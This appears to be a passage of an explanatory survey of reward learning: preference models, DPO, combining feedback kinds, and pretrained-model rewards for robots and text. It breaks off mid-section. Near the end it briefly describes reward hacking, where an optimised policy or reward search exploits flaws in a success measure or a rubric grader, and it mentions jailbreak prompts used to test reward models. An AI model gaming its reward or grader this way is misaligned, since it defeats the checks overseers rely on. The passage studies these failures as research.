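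This evidence is good, but it comes from one grid, where participants had studied the rules and the researchers had removed those who understood them poorly. A labeller who can't recognise a good move can't judge regret. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that training and the wording of the question influence which they judge. Regret is also harder to compute, because the learner has to estimate $V^*$ for every reward it considers.

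The two models agree when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, again assuming that actions have predictable results. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. The dispute therefore matters most for short clips of robots and games.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the training assumes they judge by total reward. In the corridor, the reward model would then learn to give 0 for each step forward and −2 for each step back. This equals the original reward plus a potential-based term with $V^*$ as the potential, so the best policy stays the same, provided the model doesn't also add a constant to every step. But these rewards depend on the layout of the corridor and could mislead a robot somewhere else.

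### Errors and disagreements

Random mistakes by labellers mostly raise costs, because more labels are needed. If people press the wrong button 10% of the time, the better option still wins most of its comparisons, but by a margin 20% smaller. Detecting a slight preference then takes about $1/(1 - 0.2)^2$, or 1.6, times as many labels. At an error rate of 25%, it takes four times as many.

Mistaken labels can do more damage if the loss doesn't allow for them. If a model scores two clips 8 points apart and someone accidentally picks the lower-scoring one, the loss is 8, and training may change a good prediction to reduce it. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of any answer never drops below 5% and the loss never exceeds 3. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, notes that the standard loss can lead to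 poor inferences when people make errors it doesn't model.

People also give different answers because they want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that advises American students on paying for college. Most of its users are well off and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and −1 to everyone else. It is worth 1.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model gives it a low score. The labels record which answer each person preferred, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average value from such comparisons.

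They also showed that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly, a single reward model instead ranks the options by how often each one wins against the others on average. This is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most labellers prefer A.

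Without C in the comparisons, A would have come first. The majority can also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which lowers B's average to 40%.

Whether this is a fault is debatable. Averaging everyone's points would help the students who need the grant, but it would give more influence to people with extreme views, which Siththaranjan and colleagues say could be dangerous. If the disagreement is only noise that affects every option in the same way, the model's ranking usually matches the ranking by average value.

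They propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response, with a wider range where labellers disagree. They tested it on a public dataset in which half the labels were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They then gave reward models pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful response higher, and how often its scores matched people's judgements of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

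| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers harmful response | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by its low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The range helped only when the researchers judged each response by its low end, a score the response was 99% likely to exceed. This penalises responses that some labellers favour and others condemn. The test covered only the reward models' rankings, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on these scores would behave. Judging by the low end could also penalise the Pell Grant advice, since labellers disagree about that too.

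### Training without a reward model

For language models, it is possible to skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons directly. The best-known method is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It builds on the formula from the analysis of sycophancy, in which ideal training with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ multiplies the starting probability of each response $y$ by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ and then rescales. Solving for the reward gives

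$$r(y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \lambda \log Z$$

where $Z$ is the rescaling factor for the prompt. Every policy is therefore the ideal result of training on some reward, which can be calculated from the policy's own probabilities. The factor $Z$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels in the comparison. Putting this reward into the usual loss gives

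$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(\ell_A - \ell_B)}}, \qquad \ell_y = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

for a person who prefers A. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and training has doubled the probability of A relative to B. The implied rewards differ by $\log 2$, or about 0.7, so the probability of choosing A is again 0.67 and the loss is about 0.40, as with the predicted returns of 3.2 and 2.5.

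DPO saves a good deal of work because there is no second network to train and the policy doesn't have to generate text during training. It makes the same assumptions about people as a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, because it uses the same choice model. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, both methods arrive at the same policy, so they settle disagreements between labellers in the same way.

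With limited data, the two approaches can differ. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. It falls by the same amount whether A becomes twice as likely and B stays the same, or A becomes half as likely and B a quarter as likely. In the second case, the lost probability goes to responses nobody has compared. Most pairs have only one label, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the ratio grows. Long training can therefore take the policy far from its starting point, despite the penalty built into the formula.

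A separate reward model can score those other responses, and reinforcement learning can correct the policy when it starts to produce them, though the scores may be wrong. Engineers can also test a reward model before using it, or use it to pick the best of several responses. DPO can gain some of these advantages if people keep comparing new responses from the latest policy, but then the policy has to generate text during training, which DPO otherwise avoids.

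## What other evidence carries information about a reward, and how are several kinds combined?

People give demonstrations, corrections and comparisons mostly to teach a system. People also reveal what they want when they switch a robot off, line up their shoes by the front door, or write a reward function that works in the room where they tested it. Jeon and colleagues apply the choice model to all of these by working out what else the person could have done in each case.

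### Every kind of feedback as a choice

The choice model needs a reward for every option, but a reward function scores only behaviour, and a sentence or a press of a button isn't robot behaviour. Jeon and colleagues therefore add a *grounding*, a rule $\psi$ that maps each option to the trajectory, or the range of trajectories, that it stands for. The probability that a person picks option $c$ from the set $C$ becomes

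$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

where $\xi$ is a trajectory. They call feedback that fits this formula a *reward-rational choice*. Kinds of feedback differ only in their options and their grounding.

| Evidence | What the person could have chosen | Behaviour each option stands for |
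|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Any trajectory | That trajectory |
| Correction | Any push | The planned path, bent smoothly by the push |
| Comparison | Either of the two trajectories shown | That trajectory |
| Switching the robot off | Pressing the switch or leaving it alone | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on as planned |
| Hand-written reward | Any reward the designer might have written | What the robot does in the test environments under that reward |
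| Instruction | Any instruction the robot can interpret | All trajectories that obey it, with equal probability |

If carrying on would be 3 points worse than stopping, a person with $\beta = 1$ presses the off switch 95% of the time. A press is therefore good evidence that the robot's plan had a low reward, and the robot can use that evidence when making later plans.

What an instruction implies about the reward depends heavily on what else the person could have said. A robot could obey "don't go into the water" by never moving. Suppose the person could also have said "don't move", and the robot can stand still, cross by a bridge or wade. Someone who wants a dry crossing values the bridge at 2 and everything else at 0. For them, the instruction about water is worth 1 on average, because it allows both the bridge and standing still, and "don't move" is worth 0. At $\beta = 1$ they choose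 the instruction about water 73% of the time. Someone who wants the robot to stand still would choose it 27% of the time. If both wishes were equally likely beforehand, hearing the instruction about water makes it 73% likely that the person wants a dry crossing.

Jeon and colleagues also justify this formula. If all we know about a person is how far their choices fall short of the best option on average, the formula gives the most evenly spread distribution of choices with that average shortfall. Each average shortfall corresponds to one value of $\beta$. With two options 1 point apart, $\beta = 1$ means an average shortfall of 0.27 points.

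### A hand-written reward as evidence

Designers usually test a reward in a few environments and adjust it until the robot behaves well there. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats the adjusted reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The method assumes that this reward produces good behaviour in the environments where the designer tested it, but doesn't assume the same for other environments.

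Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot that carries cups, with a penalty of 1 for each unit of height and none for passing over a laptop. The test room had no laptops, so any laptop penalty would have led to the same behaviour there, and leaving it out is no evidence that laptops don't matter. If penalties of 0 and 5 were equally likely beforehand, they still are. In an office, the path over a laptop has a height total of 7 and the path round it has a total of 9. Under the reward as written, the robot goes over the laptop. If it averages over the two possible laptop penalties instead, the path over the laptop has a total penalty of 7 + 2.5 = 9.5, so the robot goes round.

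This works only if the robot can detect laptops and the designer has allowed for the possibility that they matter. It can also make the robot too cautious, since the same argument applies to anything else the test room didn't contain, such as a rug or a newspaper.

More feedback can rule out rewards that work in training but fail in new environments. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot arm had to trade off efficiency, distance from a table and distance from a person. A reward with equal weights worked in two training environments, but so did many other rewards, and some of these produced bad paths in two new environments. With feedback assumed to be free of errors, one improved path and one comparison then ruled out every reward that chose a wrong path in any of the four environments.

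### What people leave behind

A room that people have used contains traces of their choices. Shah and colleagues (2019) proposed inferring preferences from the state of the environment when a robot first arrives. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that can reach its goal along a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is spotless, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

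This evidence can be strong. Suppose people have crossed the room 20 times and the two routes are equally long. If they didn't care about the carpet, they would take the paved path half the time, and the chance that nobody stepped on the carpet would be $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. If stepping on it lowered their reward by 5 points, then with $\beta = 1$ the chance would be 87%.

The inference depends on what happened before the robot arrived, which the robot has to guess. A spotless carpet is no evidence of what people want if nobody has crossed the room. It may also be spotless because somebody cleaned it that morning. The method considers all the histories that could have led to the present state, but the designer has to specify how far back they go. A big advantage of this evidence is that it takes none of the person's time.

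### Ratings and drawn curves

Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how well it did compared with what they expected, so praise or a numerical rating may be misleading if used directly as a reward. Their model instead treats praise as evidence that the person prefers what the robot did to what they had expected, and punishment as evidence of the opposite preference.

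In the corridor of five squares, a robot that steps back once gets a return of 95. Someone who expects it to move at random, for an average return of 85, will almost certainly praise it. Once they expect the direct walk, which has a return of 97, they praise the same behaviour only 12% of the time (with $\beta = 1$). A learner that used praise as the reward would infer that the behaviour had become worse. Scores out of 10 also depend on expectations, and correcting for this requires knowing what the person expected, which people seldom record.

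Cabi and colleagues at DeepMind used a more detailed kind of rating called *reward sketching*. A person watches a video of a robot's attempt and draws a curve that rises as the robot gets closer to finishing the task. The researchers trained a reward model on these curves and used it to score other recordings of the robot.

A progress curve over 100 video frames ranks up to 4,950 pairs of frames, although many of these pairs are nearly identical. It also shows when things went right or wrong, which a comparison of two whole clips does not. But two people may draw the same progress at different heights, so the order of moments within one curve is more reliable than a difference in height between two curves.

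### Multiplying the evidence

Suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely at first. A demonstration has a probability of 0.6 under the first and 0.3 under the second, and the answer to a comparison has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4. To combine them, the robot multiplies:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.7}{0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.42}{0.54} \approx 78\%$$

The demonstration alone would have made the first candidate 67% likely, and the comparison alone 64%. The same rule works for any number of sources, each with its own options, grounding and $\beta$.

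Multiplying assumes that once the reward is fixed, the pieces of evidence are independent, so the demonstration doesn't affect the answer to the comparison. If someone records the same demonstration twice out of habit and the robot counts both, the first candidate's probability rises to 88% even though the second recording adds no information.

The result also depends on how reliable the designer assumes each source to be. Suppose a demonstrator chose between two routes, and the chosen route is 2 points better under the first candidate and 2 points worse under the second. At $\beta = 1$, this favours the first candidate by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7. Three comparisons, each with a difference of 1 point, together favour the second candidate by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. With all this evidence combined, the second candidate is 73% likely. If the designer wrongly assumes that $\beta$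 is 2 for the demonstrator, the demonstration favours the first candidate by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, and the first candidate becomes 73% likely instead.

Independence also fails when people can choose which kind of feedback to give. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who watched a robot cross a grid containing lava and could either correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was the better response. A robot that accounted for the person's option to correct it became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, the person corrected the robot instead of switching it off, which was evidence that reaching the goal mattered.

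Robots that also learned from a person's choice of feedback type chose better paths in new environments. But when the simulated person chose the type at random, a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate drew badly wrong conclusions. If the person was at least moderately deliberate, misjudging how deliberate they were did little harm to the robot's estimate of the reward. Jeon and colleagues suggest ignoring the choice of feedback type if a person turns out to be poor at choosing.

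### Demonstrations first, comparisons after

In another set of simulations, Jeon and colleagues had a learner request either a demonstration or a comparison, whichever would narrow down the possible rewards more. Demonstrations were more useful at the start and comparisons later. One likely reason is that a perfect demonstration shows only the best path, and many rewards share the same best path. A comparison of two imperfect paths can distinguish between those rewards.

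*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref, a system that uses demonstrations to estimate roughly how much each known feature matters, then chooses pairs of trajectories for the person to compare. In three simulated tasks, a learner without a demonstration was tested against one that had a single demonstration and 10 comparisons. To match it, the learner without a demonstration needed 30 comparisons for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with a robot arm, so one demonstration replaced 10 to 25 comparisons.

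More demonstrations did not always help. With the robot arm, learning was slower after three demonstrations than after one, though still faster than after none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the poorer quality of demonstrations on that task. Several poor demonstrations can lead a learner to assign high probability to the wrong reward, and later comparisons then have to correct the error.

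The system can also keep the demonstration as an option in later questions, so that the person always has a reasonable trajectory to choose. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. Asking people to rank the options instead of picking the best one yields more information per question. In simulation, ranking three trajectories taught the learner as much as picking the best of five. That is plausible, since three trajectories can be ranked in six ways, while a choice among five has only five possible answers.

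The researchers then asked 15 people to train a real robot arm to reach a goal, keep low and avoid an obstacle. Each person used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations. Participants judged the DemPref robot better at the task and preferred that system for future use. The robot trained only on demonstrations often didn't try to reach the goal. In several cases it had learned too large a penalty for approaching the obstacle, which stood closer to the robot in one of the tests than it had in training.

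The researchers had chosen these amounts of feedback because they gave similar accuracy with simulated users. The difference with real users suggests that people's demonstrations were worse than the simulated ones. Participants steered the arm from a keyboard, which many found hard.

Comparisons were slow to collect because the computer took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so fifteen questions meant about 11 minutes of waiting. Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use.

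Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, gave a mathematical argument for starting with demonstrations. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, because the robot doesn't choose what it will show. Questions are different, because a robot that has already seen the demonstration can avoid asking about things it has learned. The total information from demonstrations $D$ and answers $q$ about the weights $w$ is

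$$I(w; D, q) = I(w; D) + I(w; q \mid D)$$

and choosing the questions after seeing $D$ lets the robot make the last term as large as possible. For a single question this is certain to be at least as good as the reverse order. For a series, the argument is less secure, because the robot chooses one question at a time and the best next question doesn't always start the best series.

Bıyık and colleagues tested whether the order matters in 100 simulations of each of four tasks, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Using the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. Leaving it out did much more harm, especially early on. The demonstrations came from a computer that knew the true reward, so they were better than most people's. The researchers set the demonstrator's $\beta$ to 0.2 here and to 0.02 in most of their other experiments, and used a $\beta$ of 1 for the comparisons.

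In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined demonstrations and comparisons using neural networks, without a list of features. The policy first learned to imitate the demonstrations, then improved on them with the help of a reward model trained on both. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Atari games are a favourable case, since a person can demonstrate them with an ordinary game controller.

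### Three kinds of evidence without a list of features

DemPref needs to know in advance which features might matter. Mehta and Losey (2024), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, removed this requirement by converting all three kinds of feedback into comparisons for a neural network:

- For a demonstration, the system bends the recorded path in random, smooth ways and labels the original as better than each bent version.
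- For a correction, it labels the person's movement as better than the robot's original movement and better than bent versions of the correction.
- For a comparison, it uses the person's answer directly.

The network learns from all these pairs using the Bradley-Terry formula. The number of pairs generated from each source determines how much that source counts, and Mehta and Losey weighted the three sources equally. Their conversion assumes that people's movements are better than nearby alternatives, but some random changes to a clumsy demonstration will improve it.

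The first test of the method used simulated people who each gave six pieces of feedback. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to better behaviour than six pieces of one kind or three of each of two kinds. With this mixture, the method did about as well as one that used Jeon and colleagues' formula and was given all the relevant features. Corrections were the most useful single kind of feedback, partly because the robot updated its reward after each one, so the next correction could address what was still wrong.

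Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm one of three tasks, again with six pieces of feedback. The mixed method came closer to the intended behaviour than adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and the method of Ibarz and colleagues on all three tasks. It clearly beat a third method, which copies demonstrations and corrections, on only one task. Six pieces of feedback is very little for the competing methods, two of which also had to train a policy by reinforcement learning. Teaching took about 10 minutes with the mixed method and more than 15 minutes with those two methods. Participants thought the mixed method learned better, but they did not find it easier to give feedback or significantly prefer giving several kinds.

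Knowing the features is still an advantage if the list is complete. In another test, 500 simulated people each gave one demonstration and 10 comparisons. DemPref did better than the neural network when it had all three relevant features, but worse when one was missing. With the missing feature, its behaviour also got worse as it received more comparisons, because it fitted every answer using only the two features it had. Collecting more feedback therefore does not fix a reward that leaves out something people care about.

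Metz and colleagues (2025) simulated six types of feedback, including ratings, demonstrations and corrections, in ten reinforcement learning environments. They found that types other than comparisons could also train good reward models. Simulated feedback doesn't show how much effort each type takes people, or which mistakes they make when giving it.

Some of those mistakes are consistent, which is a problem for methods that treat them as random noise. Mehta and Losey give the example of someone who can't reach the far side of a table, so every demonstration stops short of the goal. More demonstrations would only make the robot more confident that it should stop there. The same person could still watch two movements that cross the table and choose the better one. They suggest that a robot could use disagreements between the demonstrations and the choices to work out which kind of feedback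 is biased, but they have not yet built a system that does this.

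## Can pretrained models supply the reward?

Most of the methods so far need people to give new evidence about each task. Models trained on large general collections of text, images and video may reduce this need, because their training data already include many pictures of finished tasks and examples of good and bad answers. Researchers use these models to supply rewards in three ways, all of which still require some human input.

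| Use of the model | What it outputs | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring images or video of a robot | A number for how far the task has advanced | A description of the task, a good camera view and often labelled recordings |
| Writing reward code | A program that calculates the reward | A description of the task, a simulator and a measure of success |
| Grading text against a rubric | A yes or no for each criterion | The criteria and their weights, or examples from which a model can learn to write them |

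### Matching a picture to a sentence

An early approach rewarded a robot for looking like a description of its goal. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, a model that learned from pictures paired with captions. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers $u$, and another part turns a sentence into a list $v$ of the same length. The better the sentence fits the image, the more closely the two lists should point in the same direction, so the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

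$$r = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The researchers taught a simulated humanoid to kneel by describing the goal as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The robot had a 100% success rate on five of the eight poses they tried, including kneeling and the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of runs, but never managed to stand on one leg or cross its arms. A single rater judged the runs, counting one as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time.

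The method needed a large model and realistic pictures. Only the largest public version of CLIP could teach the humanoid its most difficult poses. In a task where a car had to climb a hill, the policy failed to learn from the simulator's plain graphics. It succeeded after the researchers added a realistic mountain texture and a second sentence that described the scene without mentioning the goal. The second sentence helped remove irrelevant parts of the image from the score.

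A single picture also leaves out what happened before. A robot holding a cup just above a shelf may be about to put it down or may have just picked it up.

### Estimating progress

A *progress reward* estimates how far a task has advanced, usually from camera images. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a July 2026 survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, distinguishes four kinds of output. The table illustrates them using a peg.

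| Output | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The task is 60% complete | The same number may mean different things in different tasks |
| Change | The last movement advanced the task by 5 points | Errors can build up when a system adds the changes together |
| Ranking | The peg is further along in this image than in that one | A system has to convert the ranking into numbers |
| Program | Code that calculates the peg's distance from the bottom of the hole | The code needs measurements that a real robot may not have |

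The easiest way to label training data is by elapsed time. If a successful demonstration lasts ten seconds, the frame at six seconds gets a label of 60%. This requires no human work beyond the demonstration, but it assumes that every second brings the robot closer to the goal. If the robot drops a peg at six seconds and picks it up again at eight, the labels keep rising in between.

### Reading progress from one word

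Another option is to show the video to a pretrained vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, and ask it to write the percentage of the task completed. Open models do this badly. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that the models had trouble writing consistent numbers, not interpreting the video, so they stopped asking for numbers.

Their prompt contains the video so far and a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, and asks whether the statement is true. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "True":

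$$r_t = \log p(\text{``True''} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

Suppose this probability is 0.01 at the start, 0.1 once the robot has picked up the peg, and 0.6 once the peg is in the hole. The rewards are then −4.6, −2.3 and −0.5. To draw a progress curve, the researchers rescale the rewards so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which makes the middle one 0.56. Rescaling requires the whole video, and it also gives a 1 to the best moment of a failed attempt. A robot that is still learning would need the unscaled rewards.

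The researchers tested the method on 497 successful recordings from four kinds of robot. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.94 with time, compared with 0.32 when they asked the same model for percentages. Robometer, a model that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained specifically to evaluate robots, reached 0.86. But on a different set of recordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when asked for percentages (0.57 against 0.43), perhaps because Google's interface forces prompts into a chat format.

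A high correlation with time is weak evidence of understanding, since a score that measured only elapsed time would have a correlation of 1 on any task. Chen and colleagues therefore also paired each video with instructions for other tasks, and report that the score depends on the instruction.

On real robots, they used the score to decide how much each step of a demonstration should count when a policy copies it. Apart from a cap and an adjustable exponent, a step's weight is the factor by which it raises the probability of "True", so picking up the peg in the example has a weight of 10. On some tasks the robot succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 of 10 for ordinary copying. Copying is a less demanding test of the score than reinforcement learning, in which the policy can learn behaviour that the model wrongly scores highly.

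### RoboReward

Training a model specifically to score robots requires recordings of failures, but most public recordings show successes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created examples of failure from recordings of successes. They paired videos with new instructions, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counted as a complete failure at cleaning the pot and a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf. They also cut videos short while keeping the original instructions. Other models wrote the new instructions and checked the labels.

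Every recording gets a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The researchers added recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people had scored robots' progress in both successful and failed attempts. They used the resulting 45,072 training examples to train two versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. People checked every example in a separate test set of 2,831 recordings.

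The table shows the average distance between each model's score and the correct one for some of the 22 models tested.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before this training | 0.892 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |

Without the altered recordings, the 4B model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. But RoboReward 8B's lead over GPT-5 mini is small, newer general models have appeared, and errors vary widely between robots. On recordings from one two-armed robot, RoboReward 8B was off by 1.394 points on average, more than twice its overall error.

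The researchers then used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks, giving the reward once at the end of each attempt. They compared RoboReward with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, and with a person who rewarded each success. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
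| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward clearly beat the other model on the monkey task, with 10 successes against 2. It is less certain that the person's rewards were better than RoboReward's. They led to 15 successes against 10, but a difference that large would occur about 19% of the time if the two were equally good. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policies trained on it, so the benchmark appears to measure something useful for training policies.

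### What happens when the robot drops something

A score at the end of an attempt does not identify which movement helped. Robometer instead scores every frame. According to *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026), Robometer learns from time-based labels on successful demonstrations, labels of success and failure, and comparisons between whole attempts. The comparisons let it learn from failed attempts, but they do not show when an attempt went wrong.

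Event2Reward adds comparisons between moments in the same attempt. If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, nobody can say exactly how much progress it lost, but the moments after the drop should score lower than those before it and those after the recovery. Write $p_t$ for the predicted progress during the setback, $p_a$ and $p_r$ for the predictions before the drop and after the recovery, and $m$ for a margin. The training loss is

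$$\max\left(0,\ p_t - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\right)^2$$

Suppose $p_a = 0.6$, $p_r = 0.7$ and $m = 0.1$. A prediction of 0.65 for the cup on the floor has a loss of $0.15^2$, or 0.0225, and the loss falls to zero once the prediction reaches 0.5.

These comparisons aren't enough on their own. A model trained further on them without clock-based labels learned to output nearly the same number for every frame, with an average range of 0.002 within an attempt. In attempts where the robot never recovered, the model satisfied 59% of the required comparisons, but the differences between its outputs were too small to guide a robot. With both kinds of label, the average range was 0.51, and the model satisfied 54% of those comparisons, compared with 42% for a model trained only on clock-based labels.

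Robot training uses the predicted progress as the potential in Ng and colleagues' safe shaping rule, so the robot loses reward when the predicted progress falls. Because the rule leaves the best policy unchanged, a poor progress model can slow learning, sometimes considerably, but should not make the wrong behaviour optimal. In one of four groups of simulated tasks, policies trained with Robometer's shaping succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 66% for the sparse reward alone. Event2Reward raised the average success rate across all four groups from 44% to 63%.

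Nie and colleagues also tried three insertion tasks on a real robot: a plug, a memory module and an Ethernet connector. After 30 minutes of training with SERL, the success rate, averaged over three training runs per task, was 23% with the sparse reward alone, 38% with Robometer and 60% with Event2Reward. In another plug test, with only one run per method, the robot reached ten successes in a row after 15 minutes with Event2Reward and after about 45 minutes without it.

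Setting up a new task required five successful and five flawed recordings, and marking the errors in the flawed ones took about a minute. Building the general model took far more work. It was trained on about 20,000 hours of robot and human video, and people inspected a collection of about 100,000 robot recordings. The system still needs the sparse reward, so somebody has to provide a way to detect success, such as a classifier trained for that task.

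### A benchmark of errors and recoveries

Mistakes are rare in most collections of recordings, so a model can miss them and still have a low average error. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, October 2026) introduces ReSTEP, a benchmark of 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles. People marked the frames in which something went wrong, such as a dropped object. In total, 263 recordings contain mistakes, and all 263 end in success.

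The researchers also built a progress model, REMORA, which keeps a running memory of earlier images. It outputs a distribution over progress values and picks the peak closest to its previous estimate. Averaging would fail when a frame could equally well come from a stage at 30% or one at 70%, because 50% matches neither. On the bottle task, picking the closest peak gave an average error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the median of the same distribution.

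REMORA had a lower average error on parcels than SARM, an earlier progress model (1.1 points against 1.8), but the two were close on bottles (3.3 against 3.5). REMORA's estimates were much smoother, but SARM put the moments of the bottle task in the right order more often.

These averages reveal little about errors, because error frames make up only 3% of the labelled frames in the bottle task and less than 0.1% in the parcel task. The correct values during an error are also partly a convention. The researchers let progress fall no faster than it had been rising, so a bottle that slips slightly can lose as much progress as one that falls back into the bin, if both errors last equally long. They did not use REMORA to train a robot.

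### Writing the reward as code

A language model can also write a reward function as a program. The best-known system of this kind is Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works by repeated trial:

1. Give GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and have it write several reward functions.
2. Train a policy on each of them in the simulator.
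3. Measure how well each policy does the task, and keep the reward function that produced the best one.
4. Give GPT-4 that function and a summary of how each of its terms changed during training, ask for better versions, and return to step 2.

This automates the trial and error that took so long by hand in the peg experiments. Eureka's rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

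A person still has to supply the measure of success in step 3, and the search will favour any reward that exploits flaws in that measure. If the measure counted a peg as inserted whenever its tip was low enough, the search could select a reward that trains the robot to put the peg down beside the hole.

Chen and colleagues point out that Eureka also depends on the simulator's exact record of where everything is. On a real robot, such measurements are often noisy or missing. This matters less if the robot needs the reward only during simulated training, as with the hand-written insertion reward that transferred to real parts. DrEureka, a 2024 successor designed for such transfers, also has the language model choose how widely to vary physical properties such as friction in the simulator, so that the policy can cope with the real world. GRACE, the method that writes programs to explain an expert's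 behaviour, needs demonstrations instead of a measure of success.

### Turning a rubric into a number

Text has no positions or distances for a program to measure. A *rubric* instead lists criteria for a good answer, usually written for one particular prompt, and a language model decides whether the answer meets each of them. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied, each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is negative for faults. The grader outputs $g_k = 1$ if the criterion holds and 0 otherwise, and the reward is

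$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a rubric for summarising the library article gives a weight of 5 to stating that the council voted to close the library, 3 to mentioning the protest, and −4 to making a claim not in the article. A summary with both facts and an invented claim scores $(5 + 3 + 0)/12 = 0.67$. One that omits the protest but invents nothing scores $(5 + 0 + 4)/12 = 0.75$. The weights set the trade-off between completeness and accuracy, which Stiennon and colleagues left to their labellers' judgement.

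Writing rubrics takes expert time. He, Li and colleagues (2025) had experts write 1,645 prompts with up to 20 criteria each for *AdvancedIF*, a test of how well chatbots follow complicated instructions. To get enough rubrics for training, they used a small set of expert examples to teach one model to write them, and a set of human gradings to teach another to grade answers. Reinforcement learning with these rubrics raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on the test by 6.7 percentage points.

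### When the grader makes mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished two ways a policy can exploit such a reward: the grader may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

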